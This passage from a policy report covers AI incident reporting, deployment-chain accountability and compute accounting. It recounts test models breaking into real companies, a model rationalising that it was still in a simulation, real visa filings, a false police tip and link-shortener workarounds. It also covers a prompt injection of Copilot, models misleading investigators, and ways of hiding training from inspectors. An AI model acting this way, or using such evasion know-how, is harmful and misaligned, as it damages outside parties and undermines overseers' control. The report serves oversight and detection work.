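The transcripts also record the models' written reasoning, which no victim could have seen. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on in all four runs. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. From the outside, all three incidents looked like break-ins using basic techniques.

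Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and contacted the organisations on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four cases, all in tests from the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

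The July review covered only cybersecurity tests, but other tests were also going wrong. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer writes that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The State Department didn't process any of them, and an official said that the model had not compromised the department's systems. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October.

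In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, on a page about an unsolved murder, the model used a police form to claim that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description. The tip was marked as spam, and the police didn't investigate it. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms. Whether this was a control incident therefore depends on how broadly the word "implicit" in the agencies' definition is interpreted.

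| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it contacted those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during cybersecurity tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |

In every row, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and more monitoring would have shortened it far more than faster paperwork. Anthropic has built a classifier that recognises when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not catch another visa case, because a model that fills in web forms may have internet access by design. Anthropic has also switched off live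 internet access in all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

Other companies took longer to report incidents after discovering them. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

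### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were working through tens of thousands of security incidents. Nobody can investigate so many individually. If a company had 30,000 incidents and a reviewer needed ten minutes for each, the review would take 5,000 hours. Finishing within 72 hours would require about 210 people working eight-hour days. The company therefore has to grade incidents by severity to decide which to look at first.

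A raw total also mixes very different events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of event. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web-reading tool, which hardly belongs in the same count as breaking into a server.

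It is also unclear what to count. Anthropic's July report could be counted as six runs, three incidents or three organisations, and the malicious package alone ran on 15 systems. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none, so a raw count makes the careful company look worse.

The agencies advise companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list a scoring system among the areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, one company may call an incident minor that another would call serious. The agencies suggest that severity depends on what the agent did as well as on the damage, which is sensible because the damage is partly luck. The police tip was harmless because it landed in the spam, but a more convincing one might have sent detectives after an innocent person. The Hugging Face models defeated a barrier that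 was meant to stop them, while Anthropic's models got in where no barrier stood in their way. That difference matters even if the victims' losses were equal.

A reasonable scheme would require a separate report for every incident in which an agent entered an outside system or sent something to it without permission, or defeated a working control. Developers could report the rest as quarterly totals by kind, with a few examples. A regulator would have to set the categories, as with the threshold on a cloud operator's telemetry, because a developer could otherwise define the serious category too narrowly.

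### Deadlines and the White House demand

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, set the usual limit at 72 hours.

These deadlines have mattered little so far because the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. SB 53, for example, counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Fischer and Presta write that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition and that no breakout has clearly met it. The federal agencies' definition would cover the visa applications and the Hugging Face breach, but it does not require anyone to report them.

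Even with a wider definition, the deadlines would cover only part of the delay, since California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took at least eight days to tell the State Department after finding the visa applications, which would have missed a 72-hour limit. But the first application was submitted more than four months before the company found it. A developer that never reads its transcripts would never trigger the deadline. A deadline therefore needs to be paired with a rule on how often developers must search their test records and which tests they must cover.

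The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, and Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because the Act defines serious incidents by outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The Commission says the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

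No US federal law clearly requires a company to report a breakout, and the White House tried to fill the gap with a statement. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed its incidents, the leaders of the government's Super Intelligence Force, the task force under Jay Clayton, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this "not optional". As Curi and colleagues point out, the task force's leaders didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to comply. They also didn't define an incident. Read literally, the demand would require companies to send Washington tens of thousands of reports, most of them about minor matters such as shortened links.

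*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's first formal meeting on 15 October. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology, and the meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules. The agencies' guidance came out the next day and uses the word "voluntary" in its first sentence. For now, compliance depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the administration. That is a real incentive for a company that wants government contracts, but it can weaken if either side's attitude changes.

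### Why the developer still has to report

Developers hold almost all the evidence about incidents in their own tests. The State Department had 20 incomplete applications, which may look much like forms that a person abandoned, and the police had one implausible tip. Neither could have traced this evidence to a test at an AI company or learned the model's instructions.

Other layers can help only a little. A cloud operator that hosts the test machines may see them connect to the internet, but it doesn't know that the developer meant to isolate them, and chip makers see nothing. The company that supplies a test environment knows more, since it set up the network and may keep traffic logs, and in Google's case an outside lab was running the test. None of the five layers is specifically for such firms. The simplest answer is to hold the developer responsible, provided that its contract requires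 the tester to hand over the logs and report problems immediately. NIST has not settled how responsibility should be divided more broadly. In May it held a workshop on incidents with more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

The developer's logs also raise fewer privacy problems than records of use. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ran on separate machines with no access to customer data, so an inspector could read the transcripts without seeing customers' conversations. The transcripts are still sensitive because they can contain the victims' passwords and a working attack method. Anthropic planned to release only one transcript at first, with light redactions, to protect the organisations involved.

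The objection is that a developer gains by keeping quiet. Google stayed silent for two months and OpenAI for one, which fits that worry, although OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating first is also plausible. A company that does report can still choose a flattering description. In its July account, Anthropic lists several ways its incidents were milder than OpenAI's and concludes that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The facts it gives support much of this, but they include Opus 4.7 attacking a company it had identified as real. Readers could weigh that fact only because Anthropic published it.

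Failing to disclose one incident can also leave others undiscovered. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had not disclosed it, the companies affected by the April break-ins might still not know about them.

### Victims, auditors and protection for those who report

The agencies advise developers to open channels for outsiders to report incidents. These would help when a victim notices something odd and suspects an AI agent. They wouldn't have helped the companies that Anthropic's models broke into, since the ones Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Developers could make the channels more useful by publishing the internet addresses of their test machines, so that a company with strange traffic in its logs would know whom to ask. The Medicare case shows that developers also need a way to report incidents to governments. A government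 that wants prompt warnings should give developers a monitored contact address.

Outside auditors would address developers' motive for silence more directly. The agencies recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators, and Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and have some access to the models. An auditor who examines known incidents can check the developer's account of them. Finding incidents that the developer missed or hid is much harder because they are so rare. An auditor who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs at random would have about a 4% chance of picking at least one of the six that involved incidents. The auditor would have to read about 15,400 runs for an even chance.

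Auditors therefore need to search every transcript with their own software or test the developer's. For example, they could add 100 invented incidents to the records without telling the monitoring team and count how many the monitor finds. If it found 60, a regulator would have reason to think the developer's real count was also too low. Auditors would also need to check that the set of transcripts is complete, perhaps by comparing it with the log of computing jobs that Dean and Larsen want developers to keep.

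The remaining proposal is to protect companies that report incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid report lists what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Without protection, a company's lawyers will have good reason to advise it to write down as little as possible. Hoefer cites work by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, which recommends that reporting regimes cover near-misses and encourage early, candid reports.

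The criminal risk in the United States may be smaller than companies fear. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires proof that someone intended to access a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta argue that this leaves no clear culprit when an agent acts alone. That weakens the case for broad immunity. A narrower protection would bar the government from using a promptly filed report as evidence when it seeks a penalty, but victims could still claim compensation and investigators could still demand the logs. Near-misses could have fuller protection, since they have no victims. Any protection should also depend on developers grading incidents honestly, because otherwise a developer could hide a break-in among thousands of trivial reports and still claim to have disclosed it.

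## Harm from AI systems in use

When an AI agent causes harm during a developer's own tests, the developer holds nearly all the evidence, but once a system is in service, the evidence is split among several companies. A customer, patient or bystander usually notices the harm first, and the organisation using the system gets the complaint. The records that would explain what went wrong are often on another company's servers.

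Automatic monitoring catches only some of these cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Engineers were already watching those services for faults. Monitoring probably misses a larger share of the harm from wrong answers that customers believe, because those answers produce no error message.

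### A cancelled ticket

Suppose a travel company uses an AI agent for customer service. A software company built the agent by fine-tuning a model that its developer hosts on rented servers. A customer asks the agent to move her flight one day later. The agent cancels her €900 ticket, tries to buy the new one and gets an error from the payment service. It then tells her the change has gone through. That evening she finds she has no ticket.

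| | Knows on the first day | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | What she asked for, the agent's reply and her loss | Whether the agent, the airline or a member of staff made the mistake |
| Travel company (deployer) | Her complaint and the time of the cancellation | Why the agent cancelled the old ticket before buying a new one |
| Software company (fine-tuner) | The agent's instructions, the payment error and any recent changes to the software | That anyone lost money |
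| Developer | The text going into and out of the model, and the model version | Which of its many requests ended in harm |
| Cloud operator | How heavily the developer used the servers | That anything went wrong |
| Chip maker | Who bought the chips | That anything went wrong |

The travel company can refund the customer from its own records, but it can't tell what to fix. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) look for causes in how people built the system, in the task and tools it had, and in the agent's own errors. Here, the payment service failed, but the software company might also have deleted an instruction to buy the new ticket first, and the agent might have misread the error as a success. All three could have contributed. An investigator would need the software company's change log, the record of calls to the payment service and the model's written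 reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Replaying the incident would also require the exact model version and settings.

Researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal a user's confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories leave out the details needed to explain how and why the assistant followed the instructions.

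The evidence may also disappear. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. If a customer discovered the missing ticket at the airport six weeks later, the default period would have ended. Under a zero data retention contract, there might be no transcript even on the first day. *Whose Risks Count?* reports a median gap of 117 days between the start of the harm and the incident date in public databases, for incidents where researchers knew both dates. An investigator who starts from a public database will often find that the default logs are gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep logs for longer when an investigation becomes necessary, but the travel company would have to ask its suppliers to do this within days of the complaint.

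### Naming the companies responsible

*Whose Risks Count?* tried to identify the deployer, provider and upstream provider in 9,001 incidents from three public databases. It used language models to read the records and news articles, and checked a sample of their answers against a human reader's. Following the EU AI Act, it defined the deployer as the organisation that used the system under its own authority, and the provider as the one that developed the system and put it on the market or into service under its own name. To find the upstream provider, the models first identified the component that failed and then looked for its supplier, because the product in the headline may not be the part at fault.

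For each role, the models recorded whether the sources named a party, described it without a name (such as "a US regional bank") or left it unknown. Two models agreed more often about providers than about deployers, which suggests it is harder to decide who was using a system than who made it. In April 2026, for example, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link Instagram accounts to email addresses the hackers controlled. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. The researchers treat Meta as both deployer and provider because it ran the assistant that the hackers exploited.

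The paper gives no overall rate for how often the sources named each role, but they named no deployer or provider in 1,706 (45%) of its 3,828 incidents of malicious use. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* found that the developer was unknown in almost half of reported incidents of all kinds. By contrast, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the AI Incident Database's field for the alleged deployer as reliably filled in nearly all records. However, the entry can be a category such as "ransomware-as-a-service actors", so a filled field may not identify a specific deployer.

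Sometimes none of the companies involved can be identified. In February 2026, an AI coding agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, after the project closed the agent's proposed code change. Shambaugh could report the harm in detail, but the AI Incident Database's account does not identify the agent's operator or underlying model.

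### What companies tell investors

The study's main analysis covers the 1,901 incidents involving a company that filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both before and after the incident. These companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers checked whether each company's filings mentioned the type of harm that occurred.

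In half of the incidents, the company did not mention the type of harm involved, either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. The share of incidents with no such mention fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the test is lenient because a general warning that AI may be inaccurate can count as disclosure.

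Companies that only deployed the system hear about harm first, but they had disclosed the risk to investors beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that only provided it.

This doesn't mean that the companies broke the law, but it does show that investor filings are a poor substitute for incident reports. A lost €900 ticket would not matter to an investor in a large travel company, however much it mattered to the customer. Private companies such as OpenAI are also missing from the 1,901 incidents, although the researchers link OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Counting upstream providers added only 53 incidents, but that check could also add only suppliers that file with the SEC.

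### The EU's chain of reports

The EU AI Act assigns reporting duties along the supply chain for "high-risk" systems, including some used in education or as safety components. Article 73 covers serious incidents, meaning those that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights.

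A deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the national authorities. The provider must report to the authorities in the country where the incident happened as soon as it finds that the AI system caused the incident or probably did. It must do so within 15 days of when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the 15 days run from when the deployer learns of the incident, a deployer that waits 12 days to inform the provider leaves it three days to report.

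The provider may need evidence from its own suppliers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A software company could use this agreement to secure access to logs before anything goes wrong.

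The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. Article 73 had its own start date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so providers will probably file few reports under it before the other rules take effect. After that, providers of high-risk systems that the Commission's AI Office alone supervises will report directly to that office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

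Even then, many harms will fall outside the chain. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The travel company's agent almost certainly would not be high-risk. Someone who uses AI for private purposes isn't a deployer, so a person whose own agent deletes their files has no duty to report it and no obvious authority to tell.

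The Act also tries to spare companies from reporting the same incident twice. For medical devices that contain high-risk AI, it limits incident reports to breaches of fundamental rights, since separate device rules cover deaths and injuries. The Commission's draft guidance would do something similar for AI in financial services, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The Act's own statistics could therefore omit patients injured by AI. To count them, someone would have to combine the two sets of records, and the device reports would need to state whether AI was involved.

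Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which also covers models in use, whether or not the system around the model is high-risk. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a developer can report only the incidents it learns about, and the Act does not require deployers outside the high-risk rules to tell the developer about serious incidents.

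### Open weights and reports from the whole chain

The developer of an open-weight model may not learn about incidents involving it, and a fault that affects many deployers could look like an isolated incident to each of them.

Matias and Zhang therefore argue that incident reporting should cover the whole deployment chain. Their proposal responds to New York's RAISE Act, which places reporting duties on developers of very large models. They want the criteria for regulation to include an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it, because training compute is a poor indicator of any of these. They also warn that the Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and they propose strong conflict-of-interest rules and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

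They also argue that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists lack reliable ways to minimise the problem. An investigator of the cancelled ticket should therefore give more weight to the payment service's record of the error than to the agent's explanation. The travel company or its software supplier could obtain that record even if the model's developer had no logs.

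The main drawback of wider reporting is the number of reports. Suppose the software company sold its faulty agent to 300 travel companies, and each had ten customers who lost a ticket. If every customer, travel company, software company and developer reported separately, the regulator would get 3,302 reports about one fault. Public databases already have this problem on a smaller scale. In March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident.

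Duplicate records can show how many people a fault affected, but someone has to match them. *Whose Risks Count?* first joined records that shared an identifier or a link to the same article. It then compared the wording of records dated within 45 days of each other and used a language model to judge which ones described the same event. The model was supposed to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident, while a missed one leaves a duplicate. A regulator could avoid much of this work by giving each fault a reference number that companies pass to their customers.

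Poor reports, such as a travel company writing only that "the chatbot cancelled a booking", are harder to fix. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help members of the public who lack technical knowledge, and they warn that more reports mean more work for authorities if staff must review each one by hand. They also describe the argument that everything should be collected because some harms look trivial one at a time but are serious in total.

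Matias and Zhang are right about who should report, but not everyone needs to fill in the same form. Deployers could report what happened, when, how much harm it caused and which product they used. Software suppliers should have to tell deployers the name and version of the underlying model so that deployers can include them in the report. With open-weight models, this information may be the only way to discover that two clinics using different software have the same faulty model. The company with the logs should then explain the cause. To limit the burden on small deployers, the duty to report could cover only serious harm, with a voluntary channel for other incidents.

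### Databases, common forms and reports from the public

Existing channels differ in who can report and what counts:

| Channel | Source of reports | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions from anyone, which editors review | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Relies on a small group of contributors |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News reports, which language models sort | Harm that occurred, and hazards that could lead to it | Misses events that the press doesn't cover |
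| Illinois channel | Developers and the public | "Critical safety incidents" | Very narrow definition |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the larger of the two databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor, and 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The AI Incident Database depends heavily on what a few volunteers notice, because 123 named contributors made 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Both databases also rely mostly on news coverage, which favours large companies and English-speaking countries.

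The press can report a harm without learning its cause. The AI Incident Database includes a customer's complaint from October 2026 that Fin, a support chatbot Anthropic used, had prolonged a $3,500 billing dispute. Anthropic was the deployer in this case, although it also develops models. The complaint alone is enough to establish that role, but not to explain why the chatbot failed.

The OECD has also proposed a common reporting format with 29 criteria, which would let authorities compare reports from different countries. Sidhu and colleagues compare this format with the Commission's form and a proposal from CSET. The Commission's form identifies the product by its registration, serial and software version numbers, and leaves the definitive root cause for a later report. The OECD format gives more space to how people were using the system, whether several AI systems interacted, and whether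 AI caused the harm directly or only contributed to it. CSET's proposal adds technical documents, such as model cards, and would make near misses reportable.

The Commission's approach suits a deployer on the first day because the deployer can report before knowing the cause. The OECD format would be more useful for finding patterns later. The two could be combined if the deployer filled in a few fields immediately and the provider completed the rest. However, a common format doesn't determine what must be reported. The EU counts only harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near harm, so their totals wouldn't be comparable.

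Illinois's emergency management agency must set up a more direct channel for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). This could help a victim whose complaint a company ignores, or an employee who sees something that management hides. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its definition of an incident is as narrow as California's. A member of the public can't tell how much compute was used to train the model behind a chatbot, and the lost ticket wouldn't qualify as an incident anyway. The state would get more useful information if it accepted any report of harm and let its staff decide which ones met the legal definition.

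### Lessons from medicines

A reporting channel doesn't guarantee that people will report. Doctors in many countries have reported suspected side effects of medicines to national authorities for decades. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared those reports with other evidence. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. Even for specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

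AI incidents could easily be reported less often than drug side effects. A doctor knows which drug a patient took and is trained to recognise side effects, while a customer may not know that a travel company's software used AI. If an AI authority received 60 reports, a reporting rate of 6% would imply about 1,000 incidents, while 18% would imply about 330 and 2% would imply 3,000. If reports doubled, harm might have doubled, or it might only be that more people had heard of the reporting channel.

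The number of reports therefore can't show whether AI is becoming safer. As with incidents in testing, a raw count makes the more open company look worse. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame the most responsible companies for harm that the least responsible one caused. To produce such statistics, a government could choose deployers at random, have trained reviewers examine a month of each one's complaints and agent logs, and count the incidents that nobody had reported.

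## Checking one layer's report against another's

A company may be able to omit an incident from its report without a trace, but a large training run is harder to hide. A data centre has a fixed number of accelerators, and each can run for at most 168 hours a week, so a secret run takes time away from other work. Compute accounting uses this limit. The company declares what its accelerators did, and an inspector confirms as much as possible and subtracts the time that work took from the total available. If the remainder is too small for a large run, the inspector can rule one out without searching for it.

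### Adding up the hours

Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, which provide 33.6 million accelerator-hours in 14 days. Its accounts might look like this:

| Use | Accelerator-hours | Share | What an inspector can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 13.44 million | 40% | Bills and token counts |
| One declared training run | 11.76 million | 35% | Re-run samples of the training |
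| Machines rented to other companies | 3.36 million | 10% | Those companies' own records |
| Idle or under repair | 1.68 million | 5% | Power readings |
| Unexplained | 3.36 million | 10% | Nothing |

The unexplained hours are equivalent to 10,000 accelerators running for the whole two weeks. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, they could do about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. If the unexplained share stays the same, the amount of compute that could be hidden keeps growing:

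| Unexplained share | 14 days | 90 days | One year | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 29 days | 289 days |
| 6% | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 482 days |
| 2% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 days | About 4 years |

Dean and Larsen hope to reach an error of 6% with their disclosure scheme. An inspector has to keep a running total, because each two-week report can look acceptable on its own. The compute left unaccounted for also grows with the company. If a company had a million accelerators, 6% would be 60,000 of them, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 48 days.

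These are upper limits. Much of an honest company's remainder is probably failed jobs and short gaps between jobs, which would be hard to use for one large run.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest shrinking the remainder by limiting the network links between groups of accelerators. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links but an outside connection too slow for large training runs. The group could still answer text prompts, which need little data. An inspector could check the network equipment, install cameras to watch it, and exclude those accelerators from the remainder without knowing what they did. The limits might not suit work with images or video, and better methods of training over slow links could make them ineffective.

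### Why honest accounts may not balance

A company's declared compute can differ from the work its chips did even when the company is honest. The backward pass in training needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so training software often discards some and recalculates them later. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a company declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. At 40% utilisation, the repeated work takes about 3.5 million accelerator-hours, slightly more than the whole unexplained remainder in the example above. A dishonest company could claim repeated work that it never did and use those hours for something else.

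*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes three ways to do the accounting. In one, an inspector counts accelerator-hours and calculates how many the declared work would need with well-tuned software. This method is simple, but it penalises inefficient companies. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 20% utilisation takes 13.9 million hours, and an inspector who assumes 40% would accept only half of them. The paper suggests giving such companies technical help, which a domestic regulator could do more easily than a rival government.

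An inspector can instead estimate the number of operations from power readings and cap how many the hardware may do for each declared operation. A strict cap would rule out the memory-saving trick, which would make training less efficient, but it suits inference better because inference doesn't normally repeat work in this way. The remaining option is to check whether the chips' power use over time matches the pattern expected from the declared work.

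All three methods will produce mismatches, so the company and the inspector need to agree in advance on how to handle them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating, but a cheat could exploit a system that accepted faults as an excuse. The RAND paper lists possible responses, starting with a request for clarification and then a closer investigation of the suspicious site. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the company switch off some of its machines.

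### Comparing sales, bills and electricity

Chip sales provide the total that the other reports have to add up to. If the company in the example had really bought 110,000 accelerators and declared 100,000, its accounts could still balance while the other 10,000 trained a secret model. An inspector would discover this only by comparing the declaration with the sales and replacement records of chip makers and resellers.

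Cloud bills, like utility meters, are good evidence because the buyer and seller have opposite interests. If a developer declares a training run of 7 million accelerator-hours but its cloud operators billed it for 10 million, the developer has to explain the other 3 million. The bills are weaker evidence when both sides want to hide the work, as they might if the operator isn't allowed to serve that customer.

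Electricity data can help check claims about idle machines. On the assumptions used earlier for servers and cooling, 100,000 busy accelerators use about 42 GWh in two weeks. If 5% of them are idle and draw a fifth of their usual power, the site uses about 4% less. But hot weather that raises the site's PUE from 1.2 to 1.25 would cancel that reduction. The utility bill alone can't show whether those machines were idle, so an inspector would need readings from the servers.

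### Sensors that the operator doesn't control

The clamped probe described earlier measured a single chip, but an inspector could also meter a whole site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of data centres and looked for the regular rhythm of many chips training in step. With a meter taking at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of training runs at sites that claimed to be doing inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

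They also tried eight ways of hiding the training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also raised the compute needed for an equally good model by 93% to 267%. The utility's existing meter would be too slow for the detection method, since most US commercial meters record only every 15 minutes or every hour.

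Power readings alone are a poor measure of how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from NVIDIA's A100 to calculate the most hidden work that a power reading can't rule out. In the worst case it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the reading set no useful limit. A schedule designed to use the expected amount of energy could hide at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% in the best case for the inspector, who could re-run the declared work under the same conditions.

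Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried another approach on a single H200. Kimpson recorded the current the chip drew while idle or doing inference, and built a detector that flagged anything different, without needing examples of training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training inserted between inference jobs, typically within three seconds.

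The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitoring 100,000 accelerators would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would have to monitor a small sample or look for alarms that occur on many accelerators at once.

The detector also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, about a minute and a half, to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The detector then completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign of a fault. It still caught ordinary training, so a test with a known training job wouldn't have exposed the problem. Inspectors would need to control the machine while they make the recording.

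### Re-running samples of declared work

Sensors can show that a chip was busy in the expected way, but an inspector may also want to know whether the declared training run produced the model. During training, developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The inspector picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them with the declared code and data. If the result doesn't roughly match the later checkpoint, the declaration is wrong.

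Suppose a run has 1,000 such segments, and 50 of them are false. Re-running 60 would take 6% of the original compute and have about a 96% chance of including at least one false segment. If only ten were false, the chance would be about 46%.

A company could try to cheat this test by joining records from two different runs. Only the segment at the join would be false, so a random sample would probably miss it. The company's code might also load finished weights hidden in the training data instead of calculating them. The RAND paper suggests checking every segment for sudden jumps in the weights, using a verifiably random order for the training data, and examining the code. The random order doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it goes. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments.

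Inference is hard to repeat exactly because the same model can give slightly different numbers for the same prompt, depending on how chips round their results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that software can predict and reproduce these rounding decisions, so an inspector who repeats the inference could expect an exact match.

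The inspector also needs the original prompts, which a host doesn't keep under zero data retention. The host could send the inspector a hash of each record, a short code calculated from it, and the inspector could choose at random which full records the host must store. Alternatively, large customers could keep their own logs and hand them over on request. Either way, customers would have to accept an exception to their contracts.

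Hashes could also stop a company from rewriting its records afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors hash and timestamp all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches that traffic.

### Six sets of checks and how ready they are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines these methods with others into six largely independent sets of checks, which it calls verification layers. It covers agreements between governments that don't trust each other, about activities that use thousands of chips for months. Each set is meant to verify compliance on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

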